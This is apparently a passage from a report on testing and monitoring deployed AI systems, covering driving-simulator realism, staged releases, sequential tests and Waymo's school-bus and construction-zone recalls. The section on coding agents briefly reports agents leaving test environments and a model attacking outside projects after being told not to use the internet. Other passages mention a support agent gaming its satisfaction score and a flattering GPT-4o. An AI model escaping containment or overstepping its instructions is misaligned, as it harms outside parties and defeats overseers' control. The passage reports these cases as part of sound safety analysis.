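Importance sampling also needs the right p. If low sun actually blinds the camera on one trip in 200, the true crash rate in the example is five times higher, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Sinha and colleagues take p from recorded drives, so their rates apply only to the mix of situations in those recordings. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses crash records instead. Each of its simulated drivers has some chance of failing to notice a vehicle, a traffic light or a sign, and the researchers tuned these chances until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched five years of data from Michigan. For the test, they multiplied the probabilities of collisions by 3,000. Matching crash records is a sensible way to estimate p, but the records mostly show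 how people drive around other people, and they may drive differently around a car with nobody in it.

### What a realism score measures

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator can mislead its users in two ways. It can be less demanding than the real world, which gives them false confidence, or it can produce failures that would not happen on the road, so that engineers waste time on faults in the simulator.

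The most direct check is to run the same software in the same situation on the road and in simulation. Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, does this and reports a realism score of 99.7%. Urtasun, its founder, gives the formula:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The distance is measured between the path the vehicle took on the road and the path it took in a detailed simulated copy of the same scene. This is a stricter check than comparing overall statistics, because two sets of drives could contain the same number of hard stops even if the real vehicle was braking for scraps of tyre and the simulated one for pedestrians who weren't there. Comparing paired runs would reveal the difference.

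But the score does not mean that the simulator reproduces 99.7% of dangerous failures. Urtasun's published examples are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, which rarely require unusual driving. An average can also hide a complete failure. A simulator that scored 99.8% in 999 scenarios and zero in one would still average 99.7%. Even small differences can matter. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, 0.3% of 500 metres is 1.5 metres, enough to turn a near miss with a cyclist into a collision. The share of real failures that the simulator reproduces would be a better measure for safety, but serious failures are rare, and nobody can ethically repeat them on the road to get more pairs.

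Waabi has published a number. Waymo told Axios, for *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, that internal benchmarks show its world model "embodies the highest level of realism to date", but neither that statement nor the February announcement includes a figure. Waymo also pointed to its safety record, with a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over 127 million miles. That is good evidence for Waymo's whole process, including its sensors, road testing and choice of routes, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed or whether the simulator would reveal a new fault in the next version.

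Independent research gives reasons to be cautious. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and road. Some of the work they cite found that different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, or that failures found in simulation only partly carried over to a physical vehicle. Only 61 of the 235 measured more than one kind of thing, such as both sensor data and the resulting driving. A study that measures only how closely simulated images resemble real ones can't show whether the remaining difference would change a test result.

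*RECAST* (2026) shows that safety results can change when the driving software stays the same and only the way the simulator draws the other cars changes. A crash in such a test may therefore be caused by the simulator's images rather than the driving software. Engineers who work on driverless systems have noticed related problems. In a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 30% of participants emphasised the lack of dynamic simulation.

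### Hazards that nobody recorded

A simulator can produce accidents that never happened, and these can reveal failures that no engineer predicted. For example, it can combine a recorded pedestrian with recorded sunlight, or make a following car faster than any in the data. But a learned simulator may be biased towards safe endings, because almost all the driving it learned from ended safely.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested whether world models can reproduce crashes, using videos of 100 real ones. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, each received a frame from half a second before the collision and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the other generated videos, the car often slowed down or left its given path, or the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed. In one Vista video, a van disappeared.

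The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving plus thousands of crash clips, with extra emphasis on the parts of the picture that contained other road users. It generated a collision in 86% of cases, but it also produced false collisions in 8% of crash-free clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the test crashes came from the same collection as its training clips. But it also did better in trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy, which were new to all the models. When the researchers used its predictions to choose between braking and driving on, the predictions led to braking every time once the dummy had begun to cross, compared with 30% of the time for Vista's.

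Vista and GEM are research models, and Waymo's model may do much better because Genie 3 was trained on far more varied video. Waymo could run the same test to find out, and publish the result. A simulator that makes vans disappear is worse than one that lacks crashes, because it makes a dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

Varied video also helps the simulator draw unusual objects, such as an elephant, even if Waymo's cars have never encountered one. But a convincing picture doesn't guarantee that the elephant moves or reflects lidar as a real one would. Typed requests, like handwritten test cases, are also limited to what engineers think to test. Automatic searches can go beyond what engineers think of, but only by changing things the simulator can vary.

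Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He also worried about learned systems that are trained and checked on synthetic data: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo partly agrees, writing in its ten lessons that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals new situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Some of its own faults were discovered only on the road. A later section on its recalls describes them.

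### Agents that need real computers

Closed-loop testing is easier in one respect for coding agents than for driverless cars. A driving simulator has to model physical conditions such as rain, but developers can test a coding agent on a computer with a real operating system and real programs, which respond to its commands just as they would in use. They don't have to model how a file behaves.

The services an agent may need outside that computer, such as web search, messaging or a company's payment service, are harder to reproduce. A developer can imitate them, as OpenAI did when it had a second model invent tool responses for its replays, but then has to judge how realistic the imitation is. Connecting the agent to the real services removes that doubt, but its mistakes can then affect other people.

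An offline test is harmless only if it is contained. A simulated car can't hurt anyone, but other agents have left their test environments and reached outside systems, according to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 that Reuters reported that December. Telling an agent to stay inside the test environment is not enough to contain it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra still attacked outside projects in two runs after the instructions had ruled out using the internet. On a real network, those attacks would have reached other people's software.

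## Staged release and live monitoring

Containment protects outsiders from a test, but it also excludes the system's intended users. To learn how they respond to a candidate version, a developer has to let some of them use it. The developer can still choose who goes first, how many people take part and whether they see the candidate's answers.

### Ways to limit exposure

Staff usually try a candidate first. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Staff noticed that it sometimes wrote the right code a line or more away from where it belonged. The team's benchmarks and live experiments had missed this, probably because a few misplaced edits barely change how many suggestions people accept. The team added such failures to a set of 19 cases for screening later versions.

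But staff are not typical users. An employee of the heater shop knows what a hot smell means and is unlikely to mention it in passing. Opt-in early access brings in volunteers from outside the company, who use the product for their own purposes and often report problems in detail. They are still self-selected and may be more skilled or patient than other customers, so their approval may reflect those traits more than the candidate's quality.

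In shadow mode, the live service sends each request to both the old and new versions, but users see only the old version's answer. Unlike a replay, this tests the new version on live requests, including sudden peaks in traffic. It can reveal crashes, delays and changed answers before anyone relies on the new version, but it requires running two models.

Shadow mode shares two limitations with replay: a candidate running on separate servers won't reveal faults in the live servers, and the user's next message responds to the live version's answer, not the candidate's. The developer also has to block or simulate the candidate's actions, because if both versions of the heater shop's assistant could issue refunds, a customer might get two. This makes shadow mode less informative for agents than for chatbots.

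The next step is to give the candidate to a small share of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains how engineers at Netflix can treat this as a controlled experiment. They randomly assign some users or traffic to the candidate and a similar group to a copy of the old version. A public holiday or a network problem affects both groups, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance probably comes from the candidate.

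An A/B test uses the same random assignment to test whether the candidate is better, and usually runs longer. Most of Gong and colleagues' tests lasted at least a week to cover both weekdays and weekends. A candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in the guardrail metrics, the measures that a release must not make worse. More than one measure is needed because a model that makes more suggestions may get more of them accepted while interrupting people more often.

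*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off at the bank Nubank. A support agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to human staff, so the bank also tracks how many problems customers solve without human help. Even a well-run A/B test can miss harm that none of its measures record, as happened with GPT-4o. It can also miss harm that appears after the test ends.

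If the results are good, the developer widens the release in steps, perhaps from 1% of users to 5%, 25% and then everyone. Some faults appear only at the later steps because they depend on server load. The developer has to keep the old version ready to run in case of a rollback. Rolling back stops further failures, but it doesn't restore files an agent has deleted or reverse a refund it has paid.

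### What developers watch

User ratings and complaints come from the people affected, but few people give them. Gong and colleagues surveyed about 200 of the most active internal users of Copilot's suggestions. Only 25 replied, and 22 of them had noticed no difference in quality. Ratings also leave out failures users don't recognise, such as a convincing false statement, and failures they enjoy, such as flattery.

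People who give up without complaining leave no rating, so some developers look at behaviour instead, but this can also mislead them. In the logs of Ren and Ahn's business-analysis agent, 79.1% of users returned within a week after a failure, compared with 60.4% after a success. The next session repeated the earlier request in 38.6% of cases after a failure and 6.4% after a success, so many users had come back to try again. Counting every return as a sign of satisfaction would have rated the agent's failures above its successes.

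Error logs miss even more problems. Ren and Ahn closely examined 107 sessions, chosen to include many difficult ones, and found signs of a problem in 55. The checks for failed or incomplete runs flagged only six of these. In most of the other 49, the agent had delivered an answer, but the user had to struggle to get it or the agent had broken one of its instructions.

Automated graders can look for such problems in a sample of live conversations. hamel.dev recommends calculating a confidence interval and investigating if its lower end falls below the team's threshold. If 950 of 1,000 sampled conversations pass, the 95% interval runs from about 93.5% to 96%. A team that requires 94% should investigate, even though the measured rate is 95%. But a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing in that sample. Graders can also miss kinds of failure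 that nobody has described to them, and they may make the same factual mistakes as the model.

Developers can also watch for shifts in the inputs. In autumn, when customers switch on their heaters for the first time in months, the shop's assistant may get more questions about smells. From this shift, the shop can learn that its earlier tests may no longer represent real use, even before anyone knows whether the answers are good. But watching the inputs won't reveal a problem that affects only the answers, such as a server fault that corrupts them.

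The release itself may also cause a shift. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses how users change their prompts in response to a new model. Random assignment helps to separate the two causes, because a cold spell changes the questions in both groups, whereas a change in only the candidate's group suggests that people are adapting to the candidate.

Some predictions can't be checked until much later. Booking.com, for example, can't check whether a guest will leave a review until the trip is over. According to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the company's research, its engineers therefore examine the distribution of a model's predictions. If a model is supposed to separate two kinds of customer, two distinct peaks are a good sign and a single peak suggests that it isn't separating them well, but a model that is confidently wrong would also produce two peaks.

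Human reviewers can recognise a problem that nobody has named yet, but they can read only a small share of conversations. Twenty people reading 100 conversations each per day would cover 0.02% of a service that handles ten million a day, and privacy rules may limit them further. Some faults are also invisible in a single conversation. A reviewer who reads one polite refusal can't tell that the assistant refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names.

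### How much harm a small release prevents

Suppose a service handles 10 million turns a day, a turn being one user message and its reply. A serious fault normally occurs once in 100,000 turns, and a new version doubles that rate. If the developer knows the old rate r₀ well, the number of turns needed to detect the new rate r₁ is approximately:

n = (z₁√r₀ + z₂√r₁)² / (r₁ − r₀)²

With the one-sided 5% level and 80% power used earlier, this gives:

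n = (1.645 × √0.00001 + 0.842 × √0.00002)² / 0.00001² ≈ 800,000

In that many turns, the developer would expect eight failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. (An exact calculation for such small counts gives about 900,000 turns, which doesn't affect the argument.)

| | 1% exposure | Full exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a day on the new version | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Time to detection | 8 days | 2 hours |
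| Extra failures before detection | 8 | 8 |
| Further extra failures if rollback takes a day | 1 | 100 |
| Further extra failures if each takes two weeks to come to light | 14 | 1,400 |

Releasing a system to a small share of users first reduces harm mainly while the developer is confirming a problem and rolling back. It doesn't reduce the harm before detection, because the developer has to observe the same number of failures either way. A small release helps most with faults whose effects appear late, such as bad financial advice that costs the user nothing until a bill arrives.

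These figures assume that somebody notices every failure as soon as it becomes visible. Suppose the developer instead relies on a grader that catches every real failure but also wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000. If the fault became twice as frequent, flags would rise from 101 to 102 per 100,000 turns, and detecting that increase from the flags alone would take about 63 million turns. If people check the flags, 800,000 turns are enough again, but they have to read about 800 flags.

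A reviewer who can check 100 flags a day needs eight days for this, regardless of exposure. In that time, full exposure would cause about 800 extra failures and 1% exposure about eight. Staging therefore also reduces harm before detection when the bottleneck is human review rather than traffic.

A staged release also lets the developer compare the two versions over the same period. In this example, 1% of users get the new version, and the other 99% provide a current rate for the old one. After a full release, the developer can only compare the new version with earlier weeks, and might mistake a change in what people ask for a fault.

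### Checking repeatedly without raising false alarms

A developer who has to wait eight days for a result will want to check the running total every morning. An ordinary statistical test keeps its stated rate of false alarms only if the developer uses it once. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, checking after each of ten equal batches of data raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, and 50 checks raise it to about 32%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix's developers were repeatedly checking results with tests designed for a single use because they wanted to catch regressions early.

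Waiting is no solution, since a severe fault would then go on harming users until the planned end of the test. Sequential tests, such as the one in AgentAssay, allow for repeated checks. One of the simplest keeps a score that starts at 1. Each turn multiplies the score by how likely its outcome would be at the doubled rate, divided by how likely it would be at the old rate. In this example, every failure doubles the score, and every 100,000 turns without one reduce it to 37% of its previous value. After k failures in n turns:

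score = 2ᵏ × e^(−n/100,000)

If the failure rate has not changed, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every turn and raise the alarm at 20, while keeping the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial to at most 5%. In 800,000 turns, 15 failures give a score of 11, but 16 give 22, which is enough to raise the alarm.

When the failure rate has doubled, this test takes about 850,000 turns on average, much the same as the fixed test. It is faster than the fixed test when the increase is larger. A tenfold rise triggers the alarm after about 56,000 turns, or little more than half a day at 1% exposure. If the candidate is safe, this simple test may never end, so Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which ends the trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

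Their test also compares the whole range of measurements, not just the averages. Netflix measures how long a film takes to start after someone presses play. A new version could leave the average wait unchanged while giving a few people very long waits. The company's engineers consider this a severe regression, and the test can detect it.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test that compares error and crash counts from several versions and allows for changes in traffic during the day. If the candidate handles 1% of requests and is no worse than the old version, it should produce about 1% of the errors, whether the service is busy or quiet.

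### The gaps that NIST found

These methods are well developed for counting crashes and delays, but much less so for judging whether a chatbot is helping or harming people. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out what is missing. Their report, also called NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and research, and reviewed 87 papers. It sorted monitoring into six categories:

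| Category | What developers check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does its job |
| Operations | Whether the service stays fast and available |
| Human factors | How people use the system and whether it serves them well |
| Security | Whether attackers can break or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and policies |
| Large-scale impacts | What it does to people and society more widely |

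Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshop comments than in the papers, and security less often. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. Participants wanted to know how people's behaviour changes as they use a system, and who the users are, since the stakes are different if many are children. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. That would make overall satisfaction look lower than it is, but a comparison between two randomly assigned groups could still be fair if both responded in the same way.

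There are also gaps in basic measurement. Developers lack correct answers for live traffic, and they often haven't agreed on how large a decline should prompt them to act. Logs may be scattered across several systems, so nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. Following users long enough to detect slow harm costs money, and competition gives companies a reason to spend it elsewhere. Databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, which makes it hard to add up their cases.

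The participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system and how often. When one company makes the model and another builds the product, the model's developer may not know how people use the product, and the company that built the product may not know how the model works. Models that anyone can download are even harder to manage, because the developer can't withdraw them after finding a fault.

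Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published findings but did not test any monitoring method. Their report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how many failures monitoring misses. Its literature review also ended in June 2025, before most of the studies of live agents described here.

### How well offline scores predict live results

Live experiments take time and expose people to faults, so developers would like to know when good results on offline tests, which involve no live users, make an experiment unnecessary. Booking.com researchers published an early and discouraging answer in 2019, based on about 150 models that the company had put into use, 23 of which they examined more closely. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, most of 46 comparisons between versions showed better offline performance, but the correlation between those gains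 and the change in bookings was −0.1. With so few comparisons, a weak positive link is still possible.

The researchers suggested several reasons. Some models may already have been so good that improving them made no difference to customers. As models improved, old and new versions also agreed more often, so there were fewer customers to test the difference on. In other cases the offline score measured the wrong thing. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. People clicked on them to compare, but the extra choice made them less likely to book.

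Newer work on language models gives mixed results. Gong and colleagues compared the scores of 20 candidates on five offline benchmarks with their A/B test results, and found no statistically significant link after correcting for the number of comparisons. They analysed the two phases of development separately, with no more than ten candidates in each, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. Worryingly, in the first phase, users tended to dismiss more of the suggestions from candidates that scored higher on a benchmark of common editing tasks. The benchmark may partly have rewarded models for making more suggestions.

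Other teams report much stronger links between offline scores and live results. Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between scores on simulated conversations and live results for Nubank's support agent. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a model's ratings of proposed product strategies correlated with A/B test results at about 0.67 to 0.74. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports the highest figure, 0.95 across ten versions of a chat model. Its offline score came from a model trained to predict how often users would give an answer a "love" reaction, and the live measure was the number of those reactions.

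That suggests the disagreement arises partly because an offline score is more likely to predict a live result when both measure the same thing. But a score that predicts approval would probably also have favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a study from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that developers deciding whether to release a change need to know whether changes in a grader's offline score have predicted changes in the live result across similar past releases. Developers often check instead whether the grader agrees with people about individual answers, which Schultzberg considers the wrong check for this decision. From the record of past releases, Schultzberg derives a rule under which developers release a change if its score rises enough, reject it if the score falls enough, and run an A/B test otherwise.

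Measurement error can make an offline score look less useful than it is. In Schultzberg's hypothetical example, the score actually explains 60% of the variation in live results, but errors in measuring the score and the results reduce the apparent figure to 24%. Developers can correct for this if they know how large the errors are.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live test measured how many people clicked. Even after correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. A headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the A/B test, so the rule required A/B tests for all 183 experiments. A clear headline is not necessarily a tempting one, so this shows that the rule can reject a score that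 predicts clicks poorly, but it is weak evidence about graders in general.

A biased grader is a more serious problem than a noisy one. Suppose a new support agent gives correct answers 65% of the time, up from 63%. The grader passes 90% of the old agent's correct answers but only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, and it wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from both. The measured pass rate then falls by 0.25 points, although the true rate has risen by two points. More test cases would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. People can detect the bias by labelling a sample of answers from both versions.

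A score that has predicted live results well can stop doing so, and a developer that releases high-scoring changes without A/B tests no longer collects the evidence that would show this. The remaining experiments cover only changes with middling scores, and their results can look normal even when high scores no longer predict good live results. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random sample of the high-scoring changes.

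## From an incident to a lasting fix

Monitoring and live experiments can reveal that a released system is failing, but the developer still has to repair the fault and keep it from returning in a later version. A full response has seven steps. The heater shop's assistant, whose shortened prompt made it overlook a heater that "smells a bit hot", can illustrate them:

1. **Notice the failure.** A customer reports a scorched wall, and staff find the conversation in which she mentioned the smell.
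2. **Contain it.** The shop restores the old prompt that afternoon, before anyone knows why the new one failed.
3. **Reproduce it.** A developer runs the conversation through the shortened prompt ten times, and the assistant ignores the smell in seven of them.
4. **Find the cause.** The developer puts the deleted lines back one at a time and finds that the instruction about smoke and hot smells makes the difference.
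5. **Repair it.** The developer writes a shorter instruction that covers any sign of overheating.
6. **Test the whole class.** The new test cases include many signs of danger, in different words and at different points in a conversation.
7. **Check real use.** After the release, staff look for missed hazards in new conversations and compare the rate with the old one.

A new test should fail on the faulty version before it passes on the repaired one. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the test detects the fault. The last two steps are the easiest to neglect, because by then the original failure no longer occurs and the team has other work to do.

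### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is an unusually well-documented example. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a stop sign on the side of the bus, and stay stopped until the bus driver retracts it. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on too early.

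Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Software dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

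This was a regression, because the courtesy feature was older but the behaviour appeared only with the new release. The behaviour came from combining that feature with the predictions. Each did something sensible by itself, so separate tests might both have passed.

Waymo did not state in the report which tests or simulations had covered stopped school buses before the release, so outsiders can't tell whether no such test existed or one existed and missed the fault. NHTSA asked for all relevant tests and simulations in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the answers to such requests may never become public. Waymo answered similar questions about a car that struck a child near a school in January 2026, but the public copy includes only the questions.

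The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring logged a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo later recognised this as the first known case. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first logged event.

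Waymo filed the recall, a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, on 10 December, when it had already updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November and reported no collisions.

### Violations after the repair

The recall did not account for all the violations in Austin, Texas. Cameras on the school district's buses recorded 19 Waymo violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's list has 12, so at least seven of these are missing from it. Some may have happened before the new software arrived, and others may have had a different cause. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs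 the district's transport, said that some cars had not stopped at all, which doesn't match the fault in the recall.

On 5 November, Waymo told the district that it had updated its software to resolve the problem. This assurance was premature, because Waymo had only begun installing the update that day. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since 5 November (Carrier Management, 2025), but these are weak evidence that the repair failed. The lawyer's letter cited 19 violations, according to an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and the district's 19 videos end on 14 November. The five violations therefore probably happened while Waymo was still installing the repair, perhaps in cars that did not have it yet.

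Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) reported at least three violations in Austin after Waymo had installed the update, so cars still running the old software can't explain them. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

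The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes one of these violations in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside met an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

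The fault in the recall can't explain this violation, because the car stopped correctly and waited for an answer. Waymo could have repaired the August regression perfectly and still had this failure. At least three kinds of failure are therefore involved:

| What went wrong | Evidence | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The software calculated that a waiting car was in the way | Waymo's recall report | The software repair of November 2025 |
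| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | NTSB's preliminary account | Better video or training for staff, or a second check before the car moves |
| A car did not stop at all | The district's description | Unknown, because nobody has published the cause |

The parking-lot session may have helped the system recognise different buses. If the car had identified what was ahead with more confidence on 12 January, it might not have needed to query remote staff. But the four-hour session used parked buses and could not reproduce a busy road with other drivers passing, and nobody has reported that it included remote staff. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January violation or of the similar ones it is investigating in Austin.

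### Why a copy of one incident is not enough

The simplest new test would be an exact copy of the 22 September event, with the same bus, approach and speed. The repaired software passes if the car stays where it is. That is a useful test of the repair, but it covers only one of the situations in which a car might pass a school bus.

In its request to Waymo, NHTSA defined the failure much more widely. Its definition covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload children, doing so or just finishing, and passing one at any time while the stop arm is out. A developer could combine these stages with other features of the scene:

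| Feature | Versions to test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the stop | Preparing, loading, finishing | 3 |
| Direction of the car | From behind, oncoming, from a side street | 3 |
| Movement of the car | Already stopped, still slowing | 2 |
| Other traffic | Waits, passes the bus | 2 |
| Car seems to be in the way | Yes, no | 2 |

The exact copy tests one of the 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. The differences matter because real incidents vary in these ways. In the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to investigate, the car came from a side street. In the January incident, the car was oncoming while other traffic passed the bus.

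Even a car that passed all 72 tests could have failed on 12 January, because the table has no row for the remote assistant. Adding that row, with three versions (a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer), gives 216 combinations. The developer then has to decide what the car should do if the assistant says there are no signals but the cameras show flashing lights.

This is easy to overlook if the team defines the class by its cause, such as "the car thinks it is in the way". That definition is right for checking the repair, but for safety the team should define the class by its result, which is a car passing a bus with its stop arm out. The result is the same whether the error came from the prediction software, a camera or a person in Michigan.

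The class could be defined more broadly still. In November 2026 Waymo filed another recall after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. A car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The defect was a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. In the school-bus regression, too, a car responded correctly to a temporary signal and then moved too soon. A team that had defined the class as "leaving before a temporary signal has ended" would have had reason to test how cars respond to police officers, crossing guards and railway staff as well as buses.

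Wider classes take more work to test. Waymo's simulator can produce the variations easily, but somebody has to decide the correct behaviour in each one, and a blanket rule that a car must never move while in doubt would leave cars blocking ambulances. A sensible compromise is to test the situations most similar to the incident thoroughly and the less similar ones with a few cases each. Hiding some of the variations from the engineers who write the repair also helps, for the same reason that teams keep part of a regression suite hidden.

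### Checking that the failures have stopped

A count of failures means little without a count of the chances to fail. Suppose a company's cars pass 12 of the 10,000 stopped school buses they meet in the autumn. In the spring, with twice as many cars, the fleet passes 12 of 20,000. The number of violations is the same, but the rate has halved. In the summer holidays, violations will fall to almost zero even if the company does nothing, because few school buses are running.

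NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus, but no such figures are public. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations in the 12 and a half weeks to 14 November, or about 1.5 a week, and five more over the next two months, or about 0.6 a week. The rate would fall like this if Waymo had removed one cause and left others, but the second period also included school holidays, and with such small numbers chance could explain much of the rest of the drop.

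In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether Waymo's repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Only five of the 24 violations Austin had counted by mid-January came after 14 November, so many of the incidents NHTSA counted must have happened later or elsewhere.

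Most of the incidents came after the repair, so repairing the regression did not end this kind of failure. The incidents did not necessarily become more frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the repair was much longer and Waymo was expanding. NHTSA has kept the total number confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, especially for Austin, where all 519 buses have cameras that catch drivers who pass them illegally. It is weaker evidence for other cities, because a car can pass a bus without anyone recording it, and even the first known case of the regression did not lead to a citation. The Los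 Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody was in a position to notice them.

It is also hard to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers without knowing how often the cars encounter stopped school buses. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all of them by people. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives a rough estimate that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at this, but notes that the company says they were better. If Waymo published its encounter data, that could settle at least part of the disagreement.

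Koopman also asks how anyone can trust a company the next time it says it has fixed a problem. A good answer would be for the company to publish a test covering the whole class of problem, the results for the old and new software, and how often the problem occurs in real use afterwards. This would also address his point that millions of safe miles on earlier software did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

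### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones had a different origin. The company began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and its earlier service on city streets had given the cars little practice with this hazard. The first construction-zone recall covered every software version since March 2022, while the school-bus recall covered less than three months of software. This suggests that the cars had never handled freeway construction zones reliably. A regression suite can't detect a fault like this by comparing versions, because no earlier version handled the zones correctly.

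Waymo gave the history of the recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall in June and began installing new software on 16 June. It began to bring back freeway rides on 25 June.

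In both the April and May incidents, cars entered a part of the road that workers had closed, but the main clue was a sign in April and a row of cones in May. The cars could easily have passed a test based on the April incidents in Phoenix while still misreading cones.

Part of the cause was again a conflict between two reasonable aims. The software sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards than to staying out of the construction zone, just as it had given too much weight to not holding up a bus. A test with only a construction zone would miss this, so the tester has to add another hazard, such as a slow truck, and vary how close it is.

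The June repair addressed more of this class of failures. It improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they detected that they might already be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car. Slowing down and remote help reduce the danger even when the first two measures fail.

But more incidents followed the repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. If there were none between June and October, those three months may not have included the layouts that caused the problem, because road works vary with the season, the contractor and the road.

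Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets and filed a new recall on 19 November.

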